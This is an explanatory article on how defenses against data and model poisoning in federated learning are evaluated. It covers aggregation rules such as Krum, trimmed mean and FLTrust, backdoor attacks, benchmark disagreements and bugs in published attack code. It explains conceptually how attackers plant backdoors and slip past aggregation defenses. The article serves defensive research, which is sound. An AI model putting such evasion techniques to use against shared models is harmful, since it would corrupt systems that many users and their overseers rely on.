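# How defenses against poisoning in federated learning are evaluated and benchmarked

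## What is tested when a federated learning defense is evaluated?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, sends it back to the clients, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since phones hold typed messages and photographs that people would rather not upload. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

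In federated learning, the server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Anyone who controls a few clients can therefore send updates that damage the shared model, which is called poisoning. Most defenses change how the server combines the updates. To evaluate one, researchers usually simulate the whole federation on their own machines, make some of the clients misbehave, and measure the resulting model. Avent and colleagues point out that most researchers have no access to millions of real devices, and they ask researchers to explain which aspects of the real setting a simulation captures and which it does not.

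### One round of training

A round has five steps. The server selects n of the N clients and sends them the current model. Each selected client trains that model on its local data. The server then aggregates the updates that come back and changes the shared model accordingly. In symbols, let w(t) be the model at round t, a list of d numbers that can run to millions, and let wᵢ be the model that client i holds after local training. The client's update is Δᵢ = wᵢ − w(t), and the server computes

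w(t+1) = w(t) + η · A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

The server learning rate η sets how far the server moves the model, and A is the aggregation rule, which is the mean when there is no defense. In some papers the clients send gradients instead of model differences. A gradient points in the direction that increases the error, so those papers have a minus sign where this formula has a plus.

How a client computes its update Δᵢ depends on the training algorithm. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient gᵢ on its data and takes one step against it, so Δᵢ = −ηₗgᵢ, where ηₗ is the client's learning rate. FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed to reduce communication, has each client take many steps before sending its update. For example, a client that goes through 600 examples 5 times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps per round. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, these extra steps cut the number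 of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedOpt, which keeps the local steps and adds a separate optimizer at the server, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The server treats the negative of the mean update as the gradient for this optimizer.

FedAvg is the special case of FedOpt in which both sides run plain gradient descent and η equals 1, so the names are a poor guide to what an experiment ran. In *SoK*, the paper behind the FLPoison benchmark suite, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found data poisoning studies that claim to use FedAvg while their code or algorithm descriptions implement FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1. With plain, equally weighted averaging, it makes no difference whether clients submit whole models or only their updates, because the mean of the clients'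 models equals the old model plus the mean of their updates. The same is true of the median, which shifts with its inputs when they all shift together. The choice does matter for defenses that depend on the length or direction of what clients send.

N and n depend on who the clients are. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks. There are typically 2 to 100 of them, by Avent and colleagues' count, and usually all of them take part in every round, so n = N. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or sensors. There may be a million to ten billion of them, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round. A device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server has no identifier to recognize it by if it returns.

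In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) simulated training a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. That makes 75,000 selections, so more than three quarters of the users never took part. A defense that tracks each client's behavior over time would have had almost no data to work with.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

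An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack leaves the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged but makes it give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. Backdoor attacks belong to the broader category of targeted attacks, which aim at specific inputs.

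Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the malicious clients' training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the clients then train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker directly alters the update before it goes to the server. Khan and colleagues consider the data poisoning attacker much weaker. Backdoor attacks often combine the two methods. The attacker trains on data containing triggers, then enlarges the resulting update so that it outweighs the honest ones.

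Plain averaging offers no protection against model poisoning. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious client can make the mean equal any vector U. If the client knows the other updates, it can do this by sending nU minus their sum, where n is the total number of clients. "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, is the standard word in this literature for participants that may behave in any way, including colluding with full knowledge of the system. Many papers call defenses against such participants Byzantine-robust.

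### The defenses that recur in comparisons

In an example with five clients and a one-parameter model, four honest clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and a malicious fifth client sends −10. The honest mean is 1.05, but the mean of all five is −1.16, so the model moves in the wrong direction. By the proof above, an attacker who wanted a mean of exactly −5 would send 5 × (−5) − 4.2 = −29.2.

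The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the updates. Sorted, the five values are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose mean is also 1.0.

Neither rule gets back to the honest 1.05. The malicious value no longer counts at its full size, but it still takes up a place in the order, which pulls the result down. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes both rules and shows that some loss is unavoidable. If a fraction q of n machines is malicious and each machine holds s examples, then for strongly convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum) no algorithm can push the error below the order of q/√s + 1/√(sn). The minimum error therefore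 grows with the share of clients the attacker controls.

The trimmed mean also depends on a guess, because the server has to decide in advance how many malicious updates per round to tolerate. This number, f, is also how many values it cuts from each end. Suppose f is 1, but two of five clients are malicious and the server receives 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, −10 and −10. Cutting one value from each end leaves −10, 0.9 and 1.0, which have a mean of −2.7. The median of all five values is 0.9, which is one of the honest values.

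Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one update and discards the rest. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. In the original example with f = 1, each total covers two neighbors. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and −10 scores about 240. Ties go to the client with the lowest number, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum counts only the nearest neighbors because, if the server summed the distances to all updates, a group of malicious clients could send extreme values that drag the center of the whole set away, and one more malicious client could then send that center and have it selected.

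Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. In this example, it returns 1.05 with m = 2. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version that picks one update, removes it and starts over, but they left open whether taking the best m in a single pass is safe. Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum anyway because it performed better than Krum. Nine years after Krum appeared, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

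Norm clipping limits the length, or norm, of each update. If an update is longer than a threshold τ, the server shrinks it to length τ, and then it averages as usual:

clipped Δᵢ = Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖/τ)

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) first considered the simpler defense of ignoring any update longer than the threshold. They assumed an attacker who knows the threshold and never exceeds it, which makes ignoring long updates and clipping them equivalent against that attacker. Clipping limits each client's influence without excluding any client. In the example with τ = 2, it changes the −10 to −2, and the mean becomes 0.44. The model moves in the right direction again, but less than half as far as the honest clients' updates alone would move it.

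FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset. In each round the server trains on that data to get a reference update. It then scores each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales all the updates to the length of the reference, and averages them, weighted by score. In the example, the update of −10 gets a weight of zero if the reference is positive.

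FLAME, a defense against backdoors, combines several of these ideas. The server clusters the updates by direction to find those that lie close together, clips these to the median length, and adds random noise meant to erase whatever is left of a backdoor. Too much noise would also erase useful learning, so FLAME tries to estimate the smallest amount that works.

In divide-and-conquer (DnC), the server takes a random subset of the parameters to save computing time, subtracts the average update, and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the updates vary most. Updates that lie far out along that direction get high outlier scores. The server then drops the highest-scoring updates, with the number dropped proportional to f.

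In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's previous update and the change in the shared model since then. It scores the client by how far the real update is from the prediction. It then averages each client's scores over several rounds, clusters the clients by score, removes the higher-scoring group as malicious, and restarts training. Khan and colleagues point out that this cannot work in cross-device learning, where the server does not receive updates from the same client in consecutive rounds.

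The table compares the assumptions. The limits on the number of attackers come from a list by Zhang and colleagues, and the FLDetector row follows Khan and colleagues' description.

| Defense | Assumption about the attackers | What the server must have |
|---|---|---|
| Krum and Multi-Krum | 2f + 2 < n | A value for f |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half of the updates | Nothing extra |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half of the updates | The number of values to cut |
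| Norm clipping | Fewer than half of the updates | A threshold |
| FLTrust | No limit on their number | A small clean dataset |
| FLAME | Fewer than half of the updates | Settings for the noise |
| DnC | Fewer than half of the updates | A value for f |
| FLDetector | Their updates fit the predictions less well than honest ones do | Updates from earlier rounds |

The honest majority has to hold among the n clients sampled in a round, not among all N clients. When the server draws a small random sample, malicious clients who are a modest share overall can, by chance, make up a large share of that round.

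Some of these rules come with proofs, but the rules still need testing because the proofs depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and lie close to the true gradient. With 50 clients and f = 10, Blanchard and colleagues' formula implies that the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must stay below about 5% of the gradient's length. As training nears a solution, the gradient shrinks toward zero and this condition fails, so Krum is proven only to bring the model to a region where the gradient is small. Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the bounds for Krum. But phones with different owners do not hold data from the same distribution, so these proofs do not cover them.

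### An evaluation as a chain of choices

Khan and colleagues depict the evaluation of a defense as a pipeline with a choice at every stage. The researcher first chooses a dataset and a model to train on it. Image datasets are the most common, such as MNIST, which has 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color photographs in ten classes. Neither is divided among clients, so the researcher has to simulate clients and split the images among them, evenly or unevenly. The researcher then chooses the training algorithm and its learning rates, number of rounds and number of local passes. The researcher also sets N, n and M, the number of malicious clients among the N, and decides whether the same clients take part in every round. Finally, the researcher chooses the attack, including what the attacker knows, and the measurement.

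Many settings define a federated learning experiment, as one of Khan and colleagues' own set-ups shows. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with FedAvg for 100 rounds, and each client made 2 passes over its data in batches of 16.

No evaluation can cover every combination of attack, defense and training setup. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses on 2 datasets, with 2 training algorithms and 2 ways of splitting the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. But every client in their simulation takes part in every round, so the results apply much more directly to hospitals and banks than to phones. They also don't show how a defense performs when the server samples only some of the clients each round.

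The choices also constrain one another. Khan and colleagues note that controlling a large share of clients becomes too expensive when there are very many of them, so a cross-device test with 20% malicious clients may assume an unrealistic attacker. They also note that uneven data affects which measurement is fair, because a good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly. The data split can also unintentionally favor a particular defense. Zhang and colleagues list Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and DnC as designed for data spread evenly across clients, and FLTrust, FLAME and norm clipping as designed for both even and uneven data. An evaluation that uses only an even split therefore tests the first four only under the conditions they were designed for.

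### The basic measurements

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the trained model classifies correctly, measured on inputs that were held back from training and carry no trigger. The usual measure for untargeted attacks is attack impact, the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls compared with training without the attack. For backdoors, it is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

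Attack impact needs a careful baseline, because a defense can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Suppose plain averaging reaches 80% accuracy without an attack, and a defended model reaches 74% without an attack and 71% with one. Measured against the defended model's own accuracy without an attack, the attack impact is only 3 points, but the attacked model is 9 points less accurate than plain averaging without an attack. Yin and colleagues give the extreme case of a server that always outputs zero, which is perfectly robust but learns nothing.

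Defenses against backdoors can also reduce a model's accuracy on its main task. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that clipping updates and adding noise strictly enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced this accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues found clipping could hold off backdoors without hurting overall performance. Readers can tell which of these happened in a given experiment only if the paper reports both the backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy on its main task.

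Accuracy and attack success rate can also rank defenses differently. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, averaged over all the data poisoning attacks they ran, the model had 73.7% accuracy with the coordinate-wise median and only 61.8% with Krum. The attack success rate, however, was 54.5% with the median and 9.0% with Krum. Someone who compared only accuracy would choose the median and get a model on which the attacks succeed more than half the time.

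## Why do papers disagree about the same defense?

Two research groups can test the same defense, report their results honestly and still reach opposite conclusions. Common reasons are that they use different settings, leave some settings out of their papers, use one name for different things, have errors in their code, or tune some methods more carefully than others.

### Different settings

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defense papers that they describe as top-tier and recorded six choices in each. The table gives the shares they found and the effect they expect from each choice.

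| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the dataset | About 30% | The task is so easy that the model survives the attack whatever the defense does |
| Data spread evenly across clients | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out |
| FedSGD as the training algorithm | About 40% | Training is slow, so the attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
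| Simple attacks | About 40% | The defense looks stronger than it is |
| A cross-device setting | 24% | The other papers do not show whether the defense works at scale |
| Results for individual clients | 4% | The other papers can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

Among these habits, using MNIST, evenly spread data and simple attacks makes a defense look better than it is, but using FedSGD makes it look worse. In Khan and colleagues' own experiments, FedAvg needed only 5% to 20% as many rounds as FedSGD, which left the attacker much less time. Readers therefore can't assume that every published defense is weaker than reported.

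Khan and colleagues write in their abstract that around 30% of the papers "solely" use MNIST. In the survey section they write that MNIST makes up 30% of the works, and in the introduction that most works use it. The difference matters because a paper that uses CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST includes at least one harder test. Khan and colleagues don't count MNIST-only papers separately in the survey section, so the safer reading is that MNIST was the most common dataset, at about 30%. FEMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in which each simulated client holds one real person's handwriting, made up 20%.

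Which attacks count as "simple" is also a judgment. Khan and colleagues use the term for random noise, swapped labels and updates with reversed signs, all of which earlier work had found weak. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged results over all their defenses on CIFAR-10, random noise cut accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, about as much as the far more elaborate Fang attack, which cut it to 50.5%. This is partly because the average includes defenses with no good way of removing extreme updates. Random noise is an easy test for a defense that does remove them. So the 40% figure is the share of papers that chose attacks Khan and colleagues consider weak, and some of those attacks may still have been hard for the particular defense being tested.

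A survey of this kind counts choices but can't show by itself that a choice changed any conclusion. Khan and colleagues tested this by re-running three defenses under different settings, and found that a defense that had looked robust could fail when only the dataset changed.

### Missing details and shared names

Differences in settings are harder to account for when papers don't report them. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that earlier backdoor papers differed in almost every setting, including the learning rates, the number of attackers and the share of poisoned examples.

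The parameter alpha of the Dirichlet partition controls how unevenly the data is spread across clients. Some papers set it to 0.2, others to 0.5 and others to 0.9. With ten classes, a given class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, and the standard deviation of that share is about 9.5 percentage points when alpha is 0.9, 12 points when it is 0.5 and 17 points when it is 0.2. At 0.2, many clients hold almost nothing of most classes and a great deal of one or two. Papers call all three settings "non-IID", which means only that clients' data do not come from the same distribution.

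The papers also differ in when malicious clients take part. In some, they take part in a single round and send enlarged updates. In others, one malicious client takes part at fixed intervals, or all of them take part in every round of the attack. A defense that removes unusually large updates can look excellent against one enlarged update and useless against a long series of normal-sized ones.

Readers often can't tell which experimental setup a paper used. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several malicious clients plant together. Most of those studies reported how many malicious clients existed, but not how many of them the server selected per round. Only selected clients affect the model, so the missing number determines how much poison reaches it. Twelve of the 19 reported no rounds with only honest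 clients after the attack stopped, so they provide no evidence on whether the backdoor would have faded. In several studies, the stated numbers of clients or shares of poisoned data contradicted each other.

Papers also tend to ignore whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. Dao and colleagues found that this matters a great deal for Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make a backdoor last longer. When attackers hold different data, their updates point in different directions, and the backdoor spreads over parts of the model that honest clients also change, so honest training erases it sooner. Three earlier papers, including the ones that introduced these two attacks, had given all attackers the same dataset, while Dao and colleagues gave each attacker its own.

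Papers may use the same name for different methods. In the original version of FedAvg, the server weights each client by the size of its dataset, but other papers give every client the same weight. Suppose that nine honest clients have 500 examples each and that one malicious client, which also has 500, claims to have 4,500. The malicious client gets half of the total weight if the server weights by dataset size, but only a tenth if it weights clients equally. Dao and colleagues use equal weights to rule out this trick.

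Zhang and colleagues remark that some supposed FedAvg studies actually run FedOpt, which has a server learning rate that can take any value. In Dao and colleagues' experiments with plain averaging, a higher server learning rate made the model learn a backdoor faster but also forget it faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the model learned the backdoor slowly and then retained it. Two groups that both report "FedAvg" could therefore disagree about how strong a backdoor is and how long it lasts.

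Multi-Krum has a similar problem. In the original method, the server has to guess f, the number of malicious updates. Dao and colleagues instead assumed that the server knows this number in each round and had it discard exactly that many updates. In rounds without an attacker it discarded nothing, so its false alarm rate was 0.0% by construction. In other rounds, the share of discarded updates that were malicious had to equal the share of malicious updates that were discarded. On CIFAR-10 both were 83.0% for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. That is a useful upper limit on what Multi-Krum could do, but no real server knows how many updates are malicious.

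Papers can also disagree because they use the same name for different attacks. The Fang attack is a general method that the attacker adapts to a particular aggregation rule. Khan and colleagues use the version aimed at the trimmed mean. Zhang and colleagues describe the version aimed at Krum and partly credit its success to how well it evades Krum. If they ran that version against every defense, their "Fang attack" result for the trimmed mean comes from an attack designed for Krum.

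Even "attack success rate" can mean different things, such as an average over rounds or a peak, because the rate changes from round to round. *BackFed* tests robust learning rate, a defense that reverses the update for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction. With this defense, the success rate of a fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but peaked at 100%. Papers would reach opposite conclusions about whether to recommend the defense depending on which number they reported.

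### Errors in the code

Bugs are common in federated learning software. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (2023) cataloged 1,119 of them in 17 general-purpose frameworks. Code released with a new attack may get even less checking. Dao and colleagues found errors in the official code for the A3FL, 3DFed and Neurotoxin attacks. The abstract of *BackFed* on the ICLR 2026 site has the strongest wording, that bugs in several attacks "artificially inflate their reported performance".

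In A3FL, the attacker optimizes the trigger, a small patch of pixels, so that the shared model reacts to it strongly. According to Dao and colleagues, the code limits the values in triggered images to between −2 and 2, when the valid range is 0 to 1. If so, the attacker can use pixels brighter than white or darker than black, which no image file can contain, and the measured success rate would be higher than any real attacker could achieve. Dao and colleagues corrected the range and found the attack significantly less effective, although they do not say by how much.

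There is some reason to doubt this criticism. Dao and colleagues write that normalized inputs must lie between 0 and 1, which is true only if normalizing means rescaling to that range. Image code often normalizes by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, these are roughly 0.5 and 0.25, so a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.5)/0.25 = −2 and a white one becomes 2. If A3FL normalizes images this way before it adds the trigger, limits of −2 and 2 are about right. Limits of 0 and 1 would then be the mistake, because they would confine the trigger to original pixel values between 0.5 and 0.75, a quarter of the available range. This would also weaken the attack, so the drop in effectiveness after changing the limits doesn't show who is right. The correct limits depend on the range of pixel values at the point where the code adds the trigger.

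They also make a broader point that holds up better. They found that most attacks add the trigger after the code has normalized the image. A real attacker has to change the image before the system processes it, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. Adding the trigger later lets the attacker set values that might not correspond to any real picture.

The code for 3DFed, an attack that disguises malicious updates, includes a version of DeepSight, a defense that measures how much the clients' updates differ, groups similar ones and discards the groups that look malicious. Dao and colleagues report mistakes in the function that computes the distances for this grouping, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. 3DFed's success against this version is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a working one, and anyone who reuses the code to compare defenses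 will underrate DeepSight.

In Neurotoxin, the malicious clients mainly change parameters that honest clients rarely update, so that honest training doesn't overwrite the backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin trains and tests its backdoor on the same dataset. A large model can memorize its training examples, so a high success rate on them doesn't show that the trigger works on new inputs, which is what an attacker needs. In addition, Neurotoxin's trigger only has to make the model classify inputs of one class (number 5) as another (number 2), while in most other studies the trigger has to work on inputs of every class. That is a legitimate choice, but it makes the success rates hard to compare.

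These errors also affect comparisons among later papers. A group that tests a defense with an attack's official code also gets any bugs in that code, while a group that writes its own code from the paper's description probably doesn't. The two groups would then report different results for the same defense against what they both believe is the same attack.

Benchmark code deserves the same scrutiny. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, 40.0% of the clients that FLDetector flagged were malicious, and it caught 20.0% of the malicious ones. Both figures are identical for all five attacks, which suggests that FLDetector wasn't reacting to the attack. The likely reason is that the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, so FLDetector rarely had the consecutive updates it needs. A coding problem could produce the same pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which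 explanation is right.

### Unequal tuning

Most defenses have settings, such as a clipping threshold, whose best values depend on the dataset and the model. Researchers who propose a new defense have an obvious reason to look for values that suit it, but much less reason to do the same for the defenses they compare it with. It is easier to run those with the values from their original papers, even if those values were chosen for a different task.

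Malicious clients working toward the same goal tend to send similar updates, so the defense FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other too closely. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it kept an average accuracy of 81.1% under model poisoning attacks on MNIST with FedSGD and unevenly spread data, second only to FLTrust's 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold has no result because its runs ended in errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that do not adapt. These failed runs are not evidence about FoolsGold's robustness on CIFAR-10, since nobody has found out how it performs there with suitable settings.

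Badly tuned attacks distort results as well, except that they make defenses look good. In the attack called "A Little Is Enough", or ALIE, the malicious clients move each parameter slightly away from the honest mean, by z standard deviations of the honest updates. The original method computes z from the number of clients and the number of attackers. It is the largest value for which the normal distribution function Φ satisfies

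Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − f)

where f here is the actual number of malicious clients. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the right side is (50 − 26)/40 = 0.6, so z is about 0.25. The formula contains nothing about the dataset or the model. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, ALIE cut the average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. They conclude that z needs manual tuning. Until someone does that, almost any defense will seem to withstand ALIE on CIFAR-10.

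Published settings can also be wrong or incomplete. FedRecover is a method for repairing a model after an attack is discovered. The server uses its record of all past updates to estimate what honest training would have produced, so clients repeat only a little of the work. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing, the FedRecover paper gives a learning rate of 0.0003. Khan and colleagues could not reach the published accuracy with that rate, but their results on the dataset agreed with the published ones when they used 0.003. They do not say whether the original value was a misprint or something else in the setup differed. A group that copied the published rate into a comparison would probably have concluded that FedRecover performs badly.

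Simple alternatives are also easy to neglect. The obvious alternative to FedRecover is to discard the poisoned model and train a new one with only the honest clients. Khan and colleagues compared the two methods, allowing each as much communication as 40 rounds of ordinary training. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, and retraining reached about 80%. FedRecover also needs a lot of storage, around 200 GB for one of their MNIST experiments.

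Lian and colleagues provide the best measurement of how a reported advantage changes when both sides get the same resources. They studied the distributed backdoor attack, in which several malicious clients each train on a piece of the trigger. The paper that introduced it compared four such clients with one client that had the whole trigger, and found the split version stronger. That comparison changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split, so Lian and colleagues added the missing case, in which several clients all use the whole trigger. Across their configurations, extra attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. So most of the reported advantage came from having more attackers. Splitting did help on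 some datasets when the pieces were at the corners of the image, but not in the compact layout of the original attack.

These cases show that inherited settings can be bad enough to change a comparison, and a reader who sees only the final table has no way to notice. They don't show that researchers tune their own defense and neglect the others, which remains an inference from their incentives.

### The trimmed mean in three papers

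Three papers tested the trimmed mean and got different results. Khan and colleagues conclude that it is robust only on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues find that MNIST is the dataset where it does worse than plain averaging. Dao and colleagues find that it stops one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 almost completely and makes another more successful.

| | Khan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
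|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fang attack aimed at the trimmed mean | Average of eight model poisoning attacks | Backdoor with a fixed trigger |
| Clients | 100, of which 20 malicious | All take part in every round | 10 of 100 per round, 10% of the 100 malicious |
| MNIST | Accuracy falls by less than 1% | 59.1% accuracy, against 62.4% with plain averaging | No result |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy falls by up to 50% | 61.8% accuracy, against 57.2% with plain averaging | Backdoor succeeds 0.8% of the time after a single round of enlarged updates (99.4% with plain averaging) and 82.6% of the time after repeated attacks (58.2%) |

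The papers contradict each other most on MNIST. Khan and colleagues got their good result with a fast FedAvg setup that reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds. They put the attack's damage at less than 1% in one place but report a fall from 98% to 96% in another. When they trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the same attack cut accuracy from 92% to 80%, so the training algorithm accounts for part of the difference.

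The data split probably accounts for more of the disagreement than the choice between FedSGD and FedOpt. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST runs with the trimmed mean, changing from FedSGD to FedOpt raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points with even data and by 9 points with uneven data. Going from even to uneven data lowered accuracy by 33 points with FedSGD and by 26 with FedOpt. Khan and colleagues' FedSGD run on MNIST used the Fang partition, which makes groups of clients with nearly identical data, while Zhang and colleagues used a Dirichlet partition with alpha at 0.5, which leaves clients much less alike.

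But uneven data can't explain the whole gap. Even with evenly spread data, the trimmed mean reached only 72.6% and 75.1% in Zhang and colleagues' runs, far below what Khan and colleagues report. Some of the remaining gap must come from the attacks. Zhang and colleagues average over eight attacks, some of them very damaging on MNIST, such as ALIE. Khan and colleagues used one attack, and they set the trimmed mean to cut exactly as many values from each end as there were malicious clients, a number that a real server would have to guess.

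The attacks also help explain why CIFAR-10 looks so much safer in Zhang and colleagues' results. Their CIFAR-10 average includes ALIE, which had almost no effect on that dataset without retuning, and possibly a Fang attack aimed at Krum. Khan and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, knew the server used the trimmed mean and designed updates to get past it.

Dao and colleagues instead measure the success of a backdoor. Their results differ between attacks because the attacker behaves differently. When the attacker sends enlarged updates in a single round, the trimmed mean cuts them off. In the repeated attack, the malicious clients do not enlarge their updates and poison only 20 of every 64 training examples, so their values mostly fall within the honest clients' range. The trimmed mean also barely helped against data poisoning in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Averaged over all their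 settings, those attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time with the trimmed mean and 76.7% with plain averaging.

This explains why the trimmed mean fails to stop the repeated attack, but not why the backdoor succeeds more often with the trimmed mean than without it. The difference may have little to do with trimming. After the attack stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging, but for only 20 with the trimmed mean. Dao and colleagues saw the same pattern, a backdoor that is easier to implant but fades faster, when they raised the server learning rate under plain averaging. They set this rate to 0.1 for the defenses that "involve a server learning rate", but their description of the settings does not list those defenses. If the trimmed mean ran at a higher rate than plain averaging, the learning rate would account for part of the 24-point gap.

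## How many clients should the simulated attacker control, and how often do they take part?

In most tests of untargeted attacks, the simulated attacker controls at least 20% of the clients. Khan and colleagues kept 20% as their default so that their results would be comparable with those of earlier studies. That share would be two clients in a group of ten hospitals, but about 200 million among the billion or so phones that have Google's keyboard installed. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how much can be learned about real systems from simulations with such an attacker.

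### The argument from cost

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that the usual percentages of attacker-controlled clients are far too high for cross-device systems. They considered only untargeted attacks and classified attackers by whether they can alter updates or only training data, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they poison repeatedly during training or once before it starts.

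That gives eight combinations, and they argue that only two make sense. Anyone who can alter updates has broken into the device, and so can also see the model. An attacker who sees the model would have no reason to use a weaker method, such as corrupting data or attacking only once. An attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to, and so gains nothing by poisoning the data repeatedly. That leaves an attacker who breaks into devices and alters their updates throughout training, and an attacker who corrupts the data once and never sees the model.

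Gaining control of devices is expensive. A cheap phone costs about $25, and the attacker then has to take full control of its operating system. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. Either way, the attacker has to stay hidden from Android's malware and abuse checks, and may need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team able to do this could turn to bank fraud or ransomware instead. They add that an insider at the app's developer who could reach at least 10% of the clients would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

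They set upper limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These are informed estimates based on surveys and an expert discussion at a Google workshop (two of the four authors worked at Google), not measurements of real attacks.

The cost argument is about the number of devices, though, while the limits are percentages. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones and costs $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. If the attacker adds the same 100,000 phones to an app with a million honest users, they make up about 9% of all clients. Reaching 20% there would take 250,000 phones, or $6.25 million, which is a lot of money but within some attackers' means. The 0.01% limit fits Google's keyboard much better than it fits an app of ordinary size, and a paper that defends a percentage by its cost should also state the total number of clients.

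### What plain averaging survived

Shejwalkar and colleagues then attacked plain averaging at these percentages on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 classes. The first four columns of numbers come from their paper. The last column, calculated from their numbers of rounds and clients per round, gives the expected number of malicious updates over all of training when 0.01% of clients are malicious.

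| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | With data poisoning (0.1%) | With model poisoning (0.01%) | Malicious updates expected in training (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 2.5 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 1.25 |

The accuracies come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning, and does not explain the discrepancy. The percentages also don't always correspond to whole clients. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure only makes sense there as the rate at which malicious updates appear.

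The last column shows why the model held up. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one client can set the mean to any value, but that client has to be in the round, and when 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round almost never includes one. In the FEMNIST runs, the server should receive a malicious update about once in 200 rounds.

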